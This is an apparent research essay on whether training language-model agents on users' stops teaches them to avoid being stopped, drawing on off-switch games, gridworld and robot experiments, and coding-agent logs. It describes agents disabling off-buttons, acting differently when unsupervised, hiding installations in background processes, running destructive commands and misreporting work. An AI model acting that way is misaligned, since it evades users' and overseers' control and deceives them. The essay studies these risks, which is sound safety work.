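Take the action from the off-switch game, with halting worth 0 and β = 1. The human stops the robot with probability 0.88 if carrying on is worth −2, and with probability 0.12 if it is worth +2. Before the stop, the robot gave a probability of 0.4 to the action being bad. After a stop, Bayes' rule raises this to

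0.4 × 0.88 / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) ≈ 0.83

This likelihood treats the start of a run very differently from a penalty on the whole transcript. Both runs begin with the steps the robot has already taken, so if the reward is a sum over steps, their rewards cancel and the stop is evidence only about what would have come next. If an agent read the right files and then began an unwanted installation, the agent would not learn from the stop to avoid reading files. The model also fits fairly well when a user stops because they already have enough help, since the rest of the answer was worth less to them than halting. It doesn't fit a user who leaves to catch a train, except as noise that lowers β.

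In this model, the human knows what the robot was about to do. The README user saw only installation commands and had to guess the rest. The agent might have edited the file a minute later. A more realistic model would compare halting with the run the user expected. Jeon and colleagues make that adjustment for another kind of feedback, explicit punishment, because experiments show that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations.

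A stop can carry more information when the user had other ways to respond. Jeon and colleagues simulate a robot crossing a grid with a patch of lava, where the human can either correct its path or switch it off. A learner that accounts for the human's choice to switch the robot off rather than correct it rules out more possible reward functions than one that considers the stop alone. The advantage disappears if the human picks the type of feedback at random. In a coding tool, a user who interrupts the agent instead of typing a correction may think the whole approach is wrong, or may have pressed stop just because it was quicker.

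### When obedience pays

If a stop is only evidence, a robot with enough other evidence may overrule it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step, infers the human's preferences from the orders so far, and then decides whether to obey. The best robot always obeys a perfectly rational human. But when the human makes mistakes, a robot with the right model serves the human better on average by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best available.

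So the robot's deference is partly temporary. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They acknowledge this as a related limit, since a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Whether the human should welcome this depends on the robot's model of the human's preferences. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which those preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model lacked some of the features, it obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still earned more than the blindly obedient one. A coding agent whose model of users covered speed and correctness, but not their dislike of new software, might dismiss the README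 stop as a mistake.

Their remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, for example, and checks whether an estimate fitted to each order alone would reproduce that order. An adequate model nearly always passes this test, so frequent failures suggest that the model is missing something, in which case the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others' long-run performance.

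Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an error elsewhere in the system can defeat both the uncertainty and the check. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The risky action then looks better whatever the human's preferences are, so no instruction can change the robot's choice, including an order to shut down. The −50 outcome happens in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can gain even in the best case.

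The faulty robot has a reasonable model of how the human behaves and is unsure about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends. But its uncertainty doesn't include the possibility that its own reward function is wrong. Carey shows that the trial period can miss such faults too. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad action.

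One reply is that the theory predicts good behaviour only from agents that care about the right thing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a human's request to shut down is a credible signal, and that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to evading it. That seems right, but an off switch is meant for cases where the agent's values or calculations have gone wrong. Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and an agent with no incentive to remove or avoid it. Chat and coding products have something like the module, since the surrounding software can end a turn whatever the model has learned. It is harder to ensure that the agent has no incentive to avoid it. When Carey gives a faulty robot a hard-coded shutdown response but also a route around the place where the button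 works, the robot takes that route. A coding agent that moved an installation to a background process the user never notices would avoid a stop in much the same way.

### From the game to ordinary training

The robot in the off-switch game is still uncertain about what the human wants when the human decides whether to switch it off, and the decision reduces that uncertainty. In ordinary training, the developer uses logged stops as evidence when fitting a reward model, then freezes the model and trains the policy against it. After that, new stops can't change the score of any transcript.

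Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves as if the average of the possible rewards were certain. They also prove that a robot certain of the human's utility U should wait for the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. Researchers in this field often worry about freezing a learned reward. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an early alignment plan to infer human values from a large record of behaviour and then train an AI to maximise the result. CIRL, also known as assistance games, was partly a response to the problems with that plan. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with current training on human feedback in the same way, because in an assistance game the assistant starts out uncertain about a reward that it shares with the user.

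The application to stops is inferred from these results rather than shown by experiment. Suppose the reward model scores each transcript by the predicted chance that the user will let the run finish. In the example with +2 and −2, a policy that announces its action to an informed user finishes 60% of the time and scores 0.6. A policy that acts without the user seeing always finishes and scores 1. The first policy is worth 1.2 to the user and the second 0.4, but training on these scores favours the second.

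A reward model that predicts stops gives hidden installations high scores because users seldom stop them. A model that instead uses stops to estimate how much users value an installation, with a likelihood like Jeon and colleagues', could avoid part of this problem. It could apply the low value it inferred from visible installations to hidden ones. But it would need information about what the user could see. Otherwise it would count every unnoticed installation as a choice to let the agent continue. Its estimates would also contain errors, and a policy trained against frozen estimates is rewarded for any transcript they overrate.

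Frequent retraining helps to correct such errors. At a pace like Cursor's, one batch of stops could improve the scores used for the next batch within hours. Within each round, however, the policy gets no reward for keeping users able to stop it, because the benefit appears only in later scores. If hidden steps have become more common in the meantime, the new log will contain fewer stops of unwanted work, and a reward model that treats the absence of a stop as approval will favour hiding even more steps.

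Alternatively, the training problem itself can keep the uncertainty about what the user wants, as assistance games do. The theory is still at an early stage. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they call the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees the human's actions but not the facts behind them.

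A model with frozen weights can still treat a stop as evidence within a conversation. After the README interruption, the history contains an abandoned installation followed by the same request, and a capable model could infer that it should leave the installation alone. Training could strengthen this response if the score covered what happens after the stop. But the same model could also have learned to make stops rarer. Responding well to a stop and leaving the user free to make one are different behaviours, and the off-switch theorem links them only for an agent that maximises the user's expected gain. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected gain. The same doubt applies to the pessimistic argument, and Clark treats it as an open question whether trained frontier models internally represent shutdown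 as undesirable.

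## Experiments with simulated agents and robots that learn from interventions

Researchers have put agents in small simulated worlds to test whether interruptions teach them to avoid being interrupted. Others have trained cars and robot arms using human interventions as the main or only training signal. The simulated agents often learned to prevent interruptions, while the robots mostly got better at their tasks. This is largely because the simulated agents could avoid interruptions without doing better work, and the robots had almost no way to do this.

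### A button that removes the interruption

A grid world is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one with an off switch. The agent walks down a corridor to a goal, earning 50 points for reaching it and losing 1 point per step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time. An interrupted agent stays in that cell, still losing a point per step, until the run ends at 100 steps. A button away from the direct route turns the interruptions off.

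The reward favors pressing the button, although it includes no penalty for the interruption itself. For example, if the direct route takes 8 steps, an uninterrupted run scores 42 and an interrupted run scores −100, for an average of −29. If the detour to the button adds 4 steps, every run that takes it scores 38.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps to see if either would ignore the button, which was the behaviour they wanted. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press it. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

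Rainbow's indifference to interruptions depended on which action it learned from. During an interruption, the software replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up". Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from "up", the move that took place. Training on "left" would have taught it that going left often fails. This correction wouldn't work for a user's stop, which supplies no replacement action.

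In a grid world from the same paper, a shortcut to the goal crosses a cell where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and no extra points if the supervisor is away. The supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can tell which. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. Q-learning did not prevent this, because the penalty is an ordinary part of the reward that depends on whether the supervisor is present. A coding agent whose users stop only the installations they notice would face similar rewards, though it would have to infer when they were likely to notice.

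### Interruptions during and after training

The timing of interruptions matters too. In *Enter the Matrix*, an agent earns 10 points for each step it spends on a blue cell, which stands for doing its job, and loses 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walks around the grid and presses a red button when passing it. Each press moves the agent away from the blue cell in a random direction, and the agent can return to it once the human leaves. The agent can also walk to the button and disable it. The agent trains for 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each.

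| When the human uses the button | Reward per run | Does the agent disable it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with a simulation that conceals the interruption | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an abrupt return from the simulation | 9,758 | Not in this layout |

When the interruptions began after training, the agent lost more than 4,300 points to 50 button presses and still did not disable the button. It had never experienced a loss of reward that disabling the button would have prevented. The agent that was interrupted during training gave up 22 points to reach and disable the button, and kept the rest of its points.

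A deployed language model with frozen weights resembles the agent that scored 5,655, if nothing in its earlier training taught it to avoid stops. Training the next version on logs of users' stops is more like interrupting the agent while it learns.

Hiding the button from the agent doesn't solve the problem. As *Enter the Matrix* points out, an agent that tries actions at random may happen to lock a door that keeps the human out. Its run then lasts longer and earns more reward, so it learns to lock the door without ever detecting a button. A coding agent could likewise learn to use background processes without representing shutdown as undesirable or representing the user at all.

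The paper tests a remedy in which the agent loses no reward when it is interrupted. When the human presses the button, software disconnects the agent from its sensors and motors and connects it to a simulated copy of the world, where it keeps working and earning reward while the human moves the real machine. After the human lets go, a frozen copy of the agent moves the machine back to the blue cell, and then the learning agent returns from the simulation. The machine spent 263 steps away from its job, but the agent still scored 9,967.

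This remedy can fail if the agent still loses a little reward when it is interrupted. Without the frozen copy, the agent had to walk back itself and lost some reward each time. It didn't disable the button in the original layout, but it did so every time when the researchers moved the button by one cell and removed the 1-point penalty for being elsewhere. With the frozen copy, it left the button alone in the new layout as well. The researchers offer no proof that their method always works. Reusing the idea with language models may also be difficult, because a grid is far easier to simulate than the rest of a user's coding session.

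### Preferences in place of the lost reward

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, took the off-switch grid from Leike and colleagues and removed the reward that interruptions had cost the agent. Their agent first learned to solve simple mazes by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the off-switch grid, it learned from a "parent" instead. In unfamiliar places it paused, proposed two moves and asked which the parent preferred. Elsewhere it sometimes recorded its moves and later showed the parent two that started from the same position. Training then minimised

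−log [ π(preferred move) / (π(preferred move) + π(other move)) ]

which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference model that gives both moves the same probability.

After 50 questions, the agent's favoured route avoided the button in all 100 repeated trials. Frye and Feige explain that the parent would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids an interruption, and that an interrupted agent has no remaining reward to lose.

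The result follows fairly directly from how Frye and Feige built the parent. It was a program that gave perfect feedback based on its own safe policy, so in effect it trained the agent to leave the button alone. Real users can only object to avoidance that they recognise. Frye and Feige also tested the button only with one-step clips. In a later stage of training, the parent judges longer clips so that the agent can learn moves with delayed benefits, but they tested that stage in a plant-watering grid. It is therefore unclear whether a parent who judged longer runs by their outcome would still discourage the agent from using the button.

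The method did well in the supervision grid, where Frye and Feige trained the agent with the supervisor present and then removed the supervisor. In 100 trials the agent never took the forbidden shortcut, though in four of them it walked into a wall. The parent gave no feedback on unwatched moves, so training never rewarded the agent for behaving differently when alone, as it would if a developer counted every unstopped run as a success.

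Asking first also reduced harm during learning. In a grid where the agent could fall into water, an agent trained from scratch by ordinary reinforcement learning drowned about 2,300 times before it learned the best route. The most cautious version of Frye and Feige's agent drowned 0.6 times on average and asked the parent about 49 questions.

### Driving as far as possible without a takeover

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used safety-driver interventions to train a small, real electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The car's reward was the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control. A takeover carried no extra penalty, but it ended the run, so the car earned no reward for the distance it would have covered. The equivalent for a language model is to give a stopped run no further reward.

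Kendall and colleagues report that the car learned the task in a handful of training runs. They also warn that the reward may teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK. Their test road had no turns to avoid, so the experiment couldn't show whether this would happen.

The safety driver could also tell the system that a takeover had nothing to do with the car's driving, for example when other motorists wanted to use the road. An "undo" command then discarded the run and restored the model to its earlier state. Deleting such runs should do little harm, because another motorist's arrival doesn't depend on how well the car was driving. Users who stop a chat model usually have no similar way to say that the answer was fine.

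Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) also removed the distance reward in *LaND*. Their wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control and took over if it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway. There were 1,926 takeovers in 17.4 km, or about one every 9 metres. A neural network learned to predict, from a camera image and a planned series of steering commands, the probability of a takeover at each coming step. The robot then chose the series whose probabilities had the lowest sum.

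In the training data, a robot counts as disengaged from the step where a person takes over until the end of the plan. In a ten-step plan, a takeover that is certain to happen at step 3 carries a penalty of 8, and one at step 9 a penalty of 2. The robot therefore delays takeovers it can't avoid. Kahn and colleagues report that it navigated better than a robot trained to imitate human driving and one trained with Kendall and colleagues' method.

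The method's main assumption is that a robot that learns to avoid takeovers will also perform the task. This is reasonable for a robot that can only steer, with a person walking behind it. But the method doesn't require any information about the task, so the training signal wouldn't penalize a robot for avoiding takeovers in some unwanted way. Distance per takeover, the usual measure of progress in this field, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a robot that had learned to avoid its supervisor would score very well.

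### Learning from the decision to intervene

Many robots learn from interventions by copying what the human does after taking over. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, point out that this can teach the wrong lesson. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, the car should learn to avoid getting into that situation, and copying the driver would only teach it to brake hard. Their method, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, uses the decision to intervene as the reward:

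1. The robot acts while a human watches.
2. If the human intervenes, the robot's step just before the intervention gets a reward of −1. All other steps get 0.
3. The human can control the robot for a few steps and then hand it back, and may intervene again later in the same run.
4. The robot's steps and the human's steps all go into one dataset.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the whole dataset, and another round begins.

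The algorithm estimates the future reward that follows each action, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. An action that always leads to an intervention 10 steps later is worth about −0.90, and one that always leads to an intervention 100 steps later is worth about −0.37. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the steps that lead up to a mistake.

In simulation, a program acted as the supervisor. It compared the robot's action with the one a separate "expert" policy would take, and intervened 95% of the time if the expert's action was clearly better and 5% of the time otherwise. Luo and colleagues compared this with interventions at random moments, and with HG-DAgger, a method that copies the expert's corrections. The figures below are averages over three experts, ranging from skilled to very poor.

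| Task | RLIF, interventions track quality | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand (success rate, %) | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking (score, where 100 is a reference expert) | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping (same scale) | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

RLIF can outperform the person or program that corrects it. When corrected by an expert that scored only about 10% on the pen task, RLIF succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 29% for HG-DAgger.

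Some of the skill also came from recorded runs. Training on the pen task began with 50 expert runs, and just copying those gave a success rate of 54%. With random interventions, the robot's success rate was well below that. On the hopping task, RLIF scored 90.9 even with random interventions, perhaps because the recorded runs contained no penalties, so training favoured similar behaviour.

Luo and colleagues also tried supervisors with worse judgement about when to intervene. On the walking task with the weakest expert, the score fell from 103 to 67 when the supervisor's judgement was mediocre, and to 34 when it was poor. This suggests that if chat users often stop a response because they are leaving or already satisfied, training on those stops could produce a much worse model, even if the model never learns to avoid being stopped.

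They then tested the method on a real robot arm with a human operator. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials.

### What the intervention has to depend on

RLIF depends on an assumption about when experts intervene: they are more likely to do so when the robot's action is worse than the one they have in mind. Given this, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

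V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Each V is the average total reward of a policy. V* is for the best policy, V_RLIF for the learned one, V_exp for the one the expert uses to correct the robot, and V_ref for the one the expert uses to judge it. The expert tolerates actions that are worse by up to δ. The number ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the expert's two policies, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so a lenient expert weakens the guarantee considerably.

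This assumption rules out stop avoidance. If the chance of an intervention depends only on the quality of the robot's action, the robot can make interventions rarer only by choosing better actions. The simulated supervisor applied its rule to the simulator's record of the situation, which the robot couldn't hide or change. With the real arm, the operator watched runs of at most five seconds and could take control by touching a 3D mouse. The arm had no way to disable the mouse or to make its worst movements only when the operator was away.

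Luo and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the peg was in the hole, and the arm succeeded in all 20 trials. It therefore probably hadn't learned movements that looked right to the operator but were wrong.

If one of the robot's actions had blinded the supervisor, the same reward would have favoured that action. A robot that blinded the supervisor at the start of a run would receive 0 at every later step, the highest reward RLIF can give, whether or not the peg reached the hole.

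Adding the same constant to every step's reward can change what an agent learns if an intervention ends the run. Luo and colleagues' algorithm gives a reward of 0 for a step without an intervention and −1 for a step with one, while their proof uses 1 and 0. The change makes no difference there, because the robot keeps going after an intervention. But a user's stop ends the run, so a coding agent that earned a point for every step before a stop would gain by making its runs longer. If it lost a point for every step instead, it would gain by ending runs sooner, even by getting itself stopped.

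Frye and Feige give an example in which such a shift changes which behaviour is best. An agent earns +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. A careful route of 7 steps scores 1, and a careless route of 5 steps scores 0. If the designer subtracts 1 at every step, the careful route scores −6 and the careless one −5, so the agent should now take the careless route. Adding a constant to all rewards was harmless in the earlier calculation because each run got a single score, but it can change which run scores best when each step has a reward and runs differ in length.

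### When people take over

The supervisor in RLIF's simulations reacts to one action at a time. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do too. Eight participants familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the quality of each step.

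By this measure, the robot's actions were about equally good when people intervened and at other times. But people tended to take over after the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or begun to fall. This may partly reflect the study's procedure, since participants first learned a protocol and intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

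Progress is also only a rough guide to when a particular person will intervene. The researchers built a model that predicts an intervention when recent progress falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on single actions predicted 45% of interventions, and 11% of its predictions were correct.

If people intervene because of a lack of progress, the step just before the intervention may not be the one at fault. RLIF gives that step a reward of −1 and relies on discounting to pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps. A user who stops a coding agent at step 40 because nothing useful has happened since step 15 may have no particular objection to step 40, so a large penalty there would teach the agent little about what went wrong.

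RLIF also did badly when Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it with real people. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. This is hard to reconcile with its quick success at peg insertion. The tasks and the people were different, and Teegavarapu and colleagues were comparing RLIF with their own method, so the result probably indicates that RLIF is sensitive to these conditions.

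People's corrections can be poor examples for a robot to copy. After the participants' corrective actions, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations that people had recorded in advance. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

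Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use the human's corrections as hints about what to try. The robot gets an ordinary reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for every step that the human controls. The bonus encourages the robot to explore actions like the human's. As the robot improves and interventions become rarer, the bonus matters less, and the robot learns mainly from the task reward.

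The difficulty is that a bonus for being corrected can become a bonus for needing correction. Q-OIL, like RLIF, uses a *critic*, a model that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation s′ and next action a′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the robot gets stuck, the human takes over, and the human's first move earns a bonus of 0.5. A single critic adds 0.5 to the value of that move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of the action that got the robot stuck then rises by up to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, because it leads to a more valuable situation. The action before that gains up to 0.49, and so on back through the run. Training would then favour getting stuck. An agent that learned this would seek interruptions, which safe interruptibility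 also rules out.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy learns from the second, optimistic critic, which adds the bonus to the human's moves. But both critics take the value of the next situation from the task critic, which never includes a bonus. The bonus for the human's help therefore doesn't raise the value of the action that got the robot stuck.

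The researchers tested this by giving the bonus to a single critic instead of two. Performance fell as the bonus increased, whereas with two critics it stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. In a 20-by-20 grid, the single critic overestimated the value of cells throughout, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal.

They also tried the method on a two-armed robot that already had a trained policy. When the task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials with Q-OIL and in none with the strongest alternative, which combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the human's corrections. When the task was to pour coffee beans from a test tube, it succeeded in 70% of trials with Q-OIL and 30% with the alternative, though from only 10 trials each. The human controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL on the first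 task and 11% on the second, compared with 25% and 24% with the alternative. Because the researchers measured success separately, the smaller share of interventions is good evidence that the robot needed less help.

### From robots to language models

The grid-world results support the main mechanism in the earlier calculation, and the A2C results show that a policy-gradient method can learn to prevent interruptions that carry no penalty of their own. But these agents start without any knowledge and find the button by trial and error, whereas a language model starts with many learned behaviours. Some of these, such as running commands in the background, might help it learn to avoid stops faster, while habits of reporting its work and asking permission might slow that learning. We can't determine from grid-world experiments which effect is stronger.

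The robot experiments are more encouraging, since a robot can learn a precise physical skill in 20 minutes from a human's decisions to intervene. How much of this applies to language models probably depends on how closely the user resembles RLIF's operator. The resemblance is fairly close when the user reads a short answer to the end and knows the subject well enough to judge it, but not when the user starts a coding agent and returns an hour later, because most of the agent's actions happen when nobody is there to intervene.

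The operators intervened to help the robot learn, whereas a user who stops a chat model is usually trying to save time. After intervening, the operators could show the robot a better movement or at least put it somewhere more useful. A user's stop ends the run without a correction, unless the user adds one in the next message. Q-OIL also relies on a separate reward for completing the task, which a developer with only logs of stops doesn't have.

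In the grid worlds, agents can prevent interventions, but the humans are simulated. The robot experiments use real people and give the robot no action that could prevent them from intervening. A direct test could combine the two by repeating the peg task and giving the arm a command that freezes the operator's camera feed for a few seconds. The researchers would count how often the arm used the command, how often the operator intervened and how often the peg ended up in the hole. If the arm froze the feed more often and interventions fell, but it missed the hole as often as before, it would have learned to avoid being stopped.

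## What logs of real use show about why people stop

Unlike the operators in the robot experiments, users of chat models and coding agents stop for their own reasons, and those reasons determine what training on their stops can teach. The off-switch game also left open how often users stop work that was going well. Published analyses of coding logs give fairly good figures for how often people interrupt an agent and rough figures for why, but they contain little evidence of how often people should have interrupted and didn't.

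### How often people interrupt a coding agent

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic counted interruptions in Claude Code by turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, so a newcomer can turn down an unwanted command before it runs and seldom needs to interrupt. Someone who has switched the requests off has to interrupt instead. If the README user had been approving each step, the same objection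 might have been logged as a "No" to the first installation command. A developer who counted only interruptions would conclude that newcomers object less, when they may just object at a different point.

Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and people interrupt more on complex tasks. Users who disliked the tool presumably also left before becoming experienced.

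The SWE-chat collection gives a partial outside check on Anthropic's results. Its September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. For the comparison, Baumann and colleagues counted only the Claude Code sessions and found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, users let the agent finish and then pushed back with a correction, a refusal or a report that something didn't work. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

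That last figure conflicts with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The two studies cover different groups of users and may use different definitions. Baumann and colleagues' example of an agent's question is a call to a dedicated question tool, whereas Anthropic had Claude read the turns and judge why the agent stopped. Asking first is probably the most welcome way for an agent to reduce stops. But if two studies of the same product disagree about how often it asks, a developer will find it hard to tell whether a falling stop rate came from better questions.

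SWE-chat covers developers who work in public repositories, installed a particular logging tool and agreed to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. Between the April and September releases, the sample grew from 205 to 707 repositories, the share of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% to 59%. Work based on the April release reports interruptions at 5% of turns and pushback at 41%. Differences of a few points between releases may therefore reflect who joined the sample rather than how the agents behaved.

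### The reasons for interrupting

For Anthropic's breakdown of reasons, Claude read and sorted the sample of 500,000 interruptions described earlier. The right-hand column below is an inference about what a developer would discourage by penalising the whole run.

| Why people interrupted | Share | What a penalty would discourage |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Mistakes, but also work that lacked a fact the user hadn't given |
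| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Needless work, but also slow servers and long tasks |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Being useful early |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing | 7% | Reaching the point where the user takes over |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | Following the original request |

These reasons cover 68% of the interruptions, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive. The last three, which make up 19%, don't suggest that the agent did anything wrong. If users interrupt 5% of turns, they interrupt sound work for one of these three reasons in about 1% of turns. If all the interruptions missing from the table also stopped sound work, the figure would be about 2.5%. The true rate could be even higher, because some of the slowness and missing context wasn't the agent's fault.

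The labels are also likely to favour some reasons over others. Claude could easily recognise a correction when the user typed one after interrupting, but it had much less evidence of the reason when the user interrupted and left without typing anything.

The 17% who found the agent slow or excessive resemble the participants in the Q-OIL robot study, who tended to take over when progress had stalled. In both cases, the last step before the person intervened may not have caused the problem.

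Interruptions that change the request are poor grounds for a penalty. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a code repository, in which a simulated user interrupts midway to add a requirement, correct a mistake in the original request or withdraw a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the message. This gap is partly due to the benchmark's design, because Zou and colleagues wrote the tasks so that the missing message was necessary. The scenarios are also synthetic, so they can't show how often real users interrupt in this way, but they do show that an interruption can be the reason a run succeeds. Before the interruption, the agent was working on the request it had been given, and a penalty on those steps would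 teach it to follow such requests less.

### Stops that follow a visible plan

Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action before the interruption was the tool call Claude Code makes to leave planning mode after finishing a plan. This call makes up only about 0.1% of all tool calls in the dataset. They conclude that users often step in between planning and execution, before the agent has changed any code.

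This is the closest case in the logs to the invented agent that shows its plan. Showing a plan leads users to stop the agent, and they do so when they lose least by stopping. Some of these records may show users declining a plan rather than halting work in progress, but a rule that scores interruptions would treat both the same. A penalty for interruptions would fall heavily on runs that gave the user an early chance to object. An agent could avoid all these interruptions by skipping the planning mode and starting on the code. The logs contain no evidence that any agent has learned to do so.

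### Objections after the turn

Users push back about ten times as often as they interrupt, so a developer may prefer to train on their follow-up messages. But these messages also need interpretation. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort them, and its instructions counted a change of requirements as a correction. "On second thought, skip the tests" would therefore count as pushback, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The researchers also had people label 100 messages, and the model's labels matched theirs on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time.

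A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for "misalignment", a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. More than a quarter of the sessions came from the earlier SWE-chat release, so the sample isn't independent of that dataset. A language model flagged 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass removed almost half, leaving 16,118, in part because the model had flagged behaviour that it rated as bad but that the developer had shown no dissatisfaction with. Two human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine.

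Tang and colleagues report about 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat. In the same SWE-chat release, users pushed back in 41% of turns. The gap is partly because one episode can span several turns and because the search favoured precision over completeness. Still, an eightfold difference on overlapping data suggests that "pushback" includes a lot of ordinary steering. A developer who used every such message as a negative label would also penalise many turns in which the model had not failed.

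Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes, making this the most common category. The share was 49.49% in command-line sessions and 32.26% in code editors. Some agents ran destructive commands without permission, while others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of episodes and misreported the state of their own work in 22.58%, for example by announcing a fix that the developer then found didn't work. An episode can belong to more than one category.

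Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in the conversation in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. If training on users' reactions made people less likely to object, agents would probably make fewer of these visible repairs, since most followed an objection.

Over the 15 months to April 2026, episodes became less frequent per turn, but a growing share involved violated constraints or inaccurate self-reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers may be rewarding correct code and messages that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Stop avoidance could also produce this pattern, as could a change in the mix of models, tasks and users. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

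### What users don't notice or don't mention

By definition, Tang and colleagues' episodes exclude failures that the developer handled without objecting in the conversation, such as by discarding the agent's work or repairing a line by hand. They point out that a broken instruction tends to provoke a complaint, whereas a developer working in an editor may fix a small coding error without comment. The 38.33% therefore partly reflects which failures people complain about. Similarly, a false report of success is counted only if the developer catches it.

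Baumann and colleagues also estimate how much the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat might change their average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9, and at 30% it would fall to 51.2. This correction assumes that abandoned sessions were worthless, but some users may have abandoned the code after learning what they needed from it.

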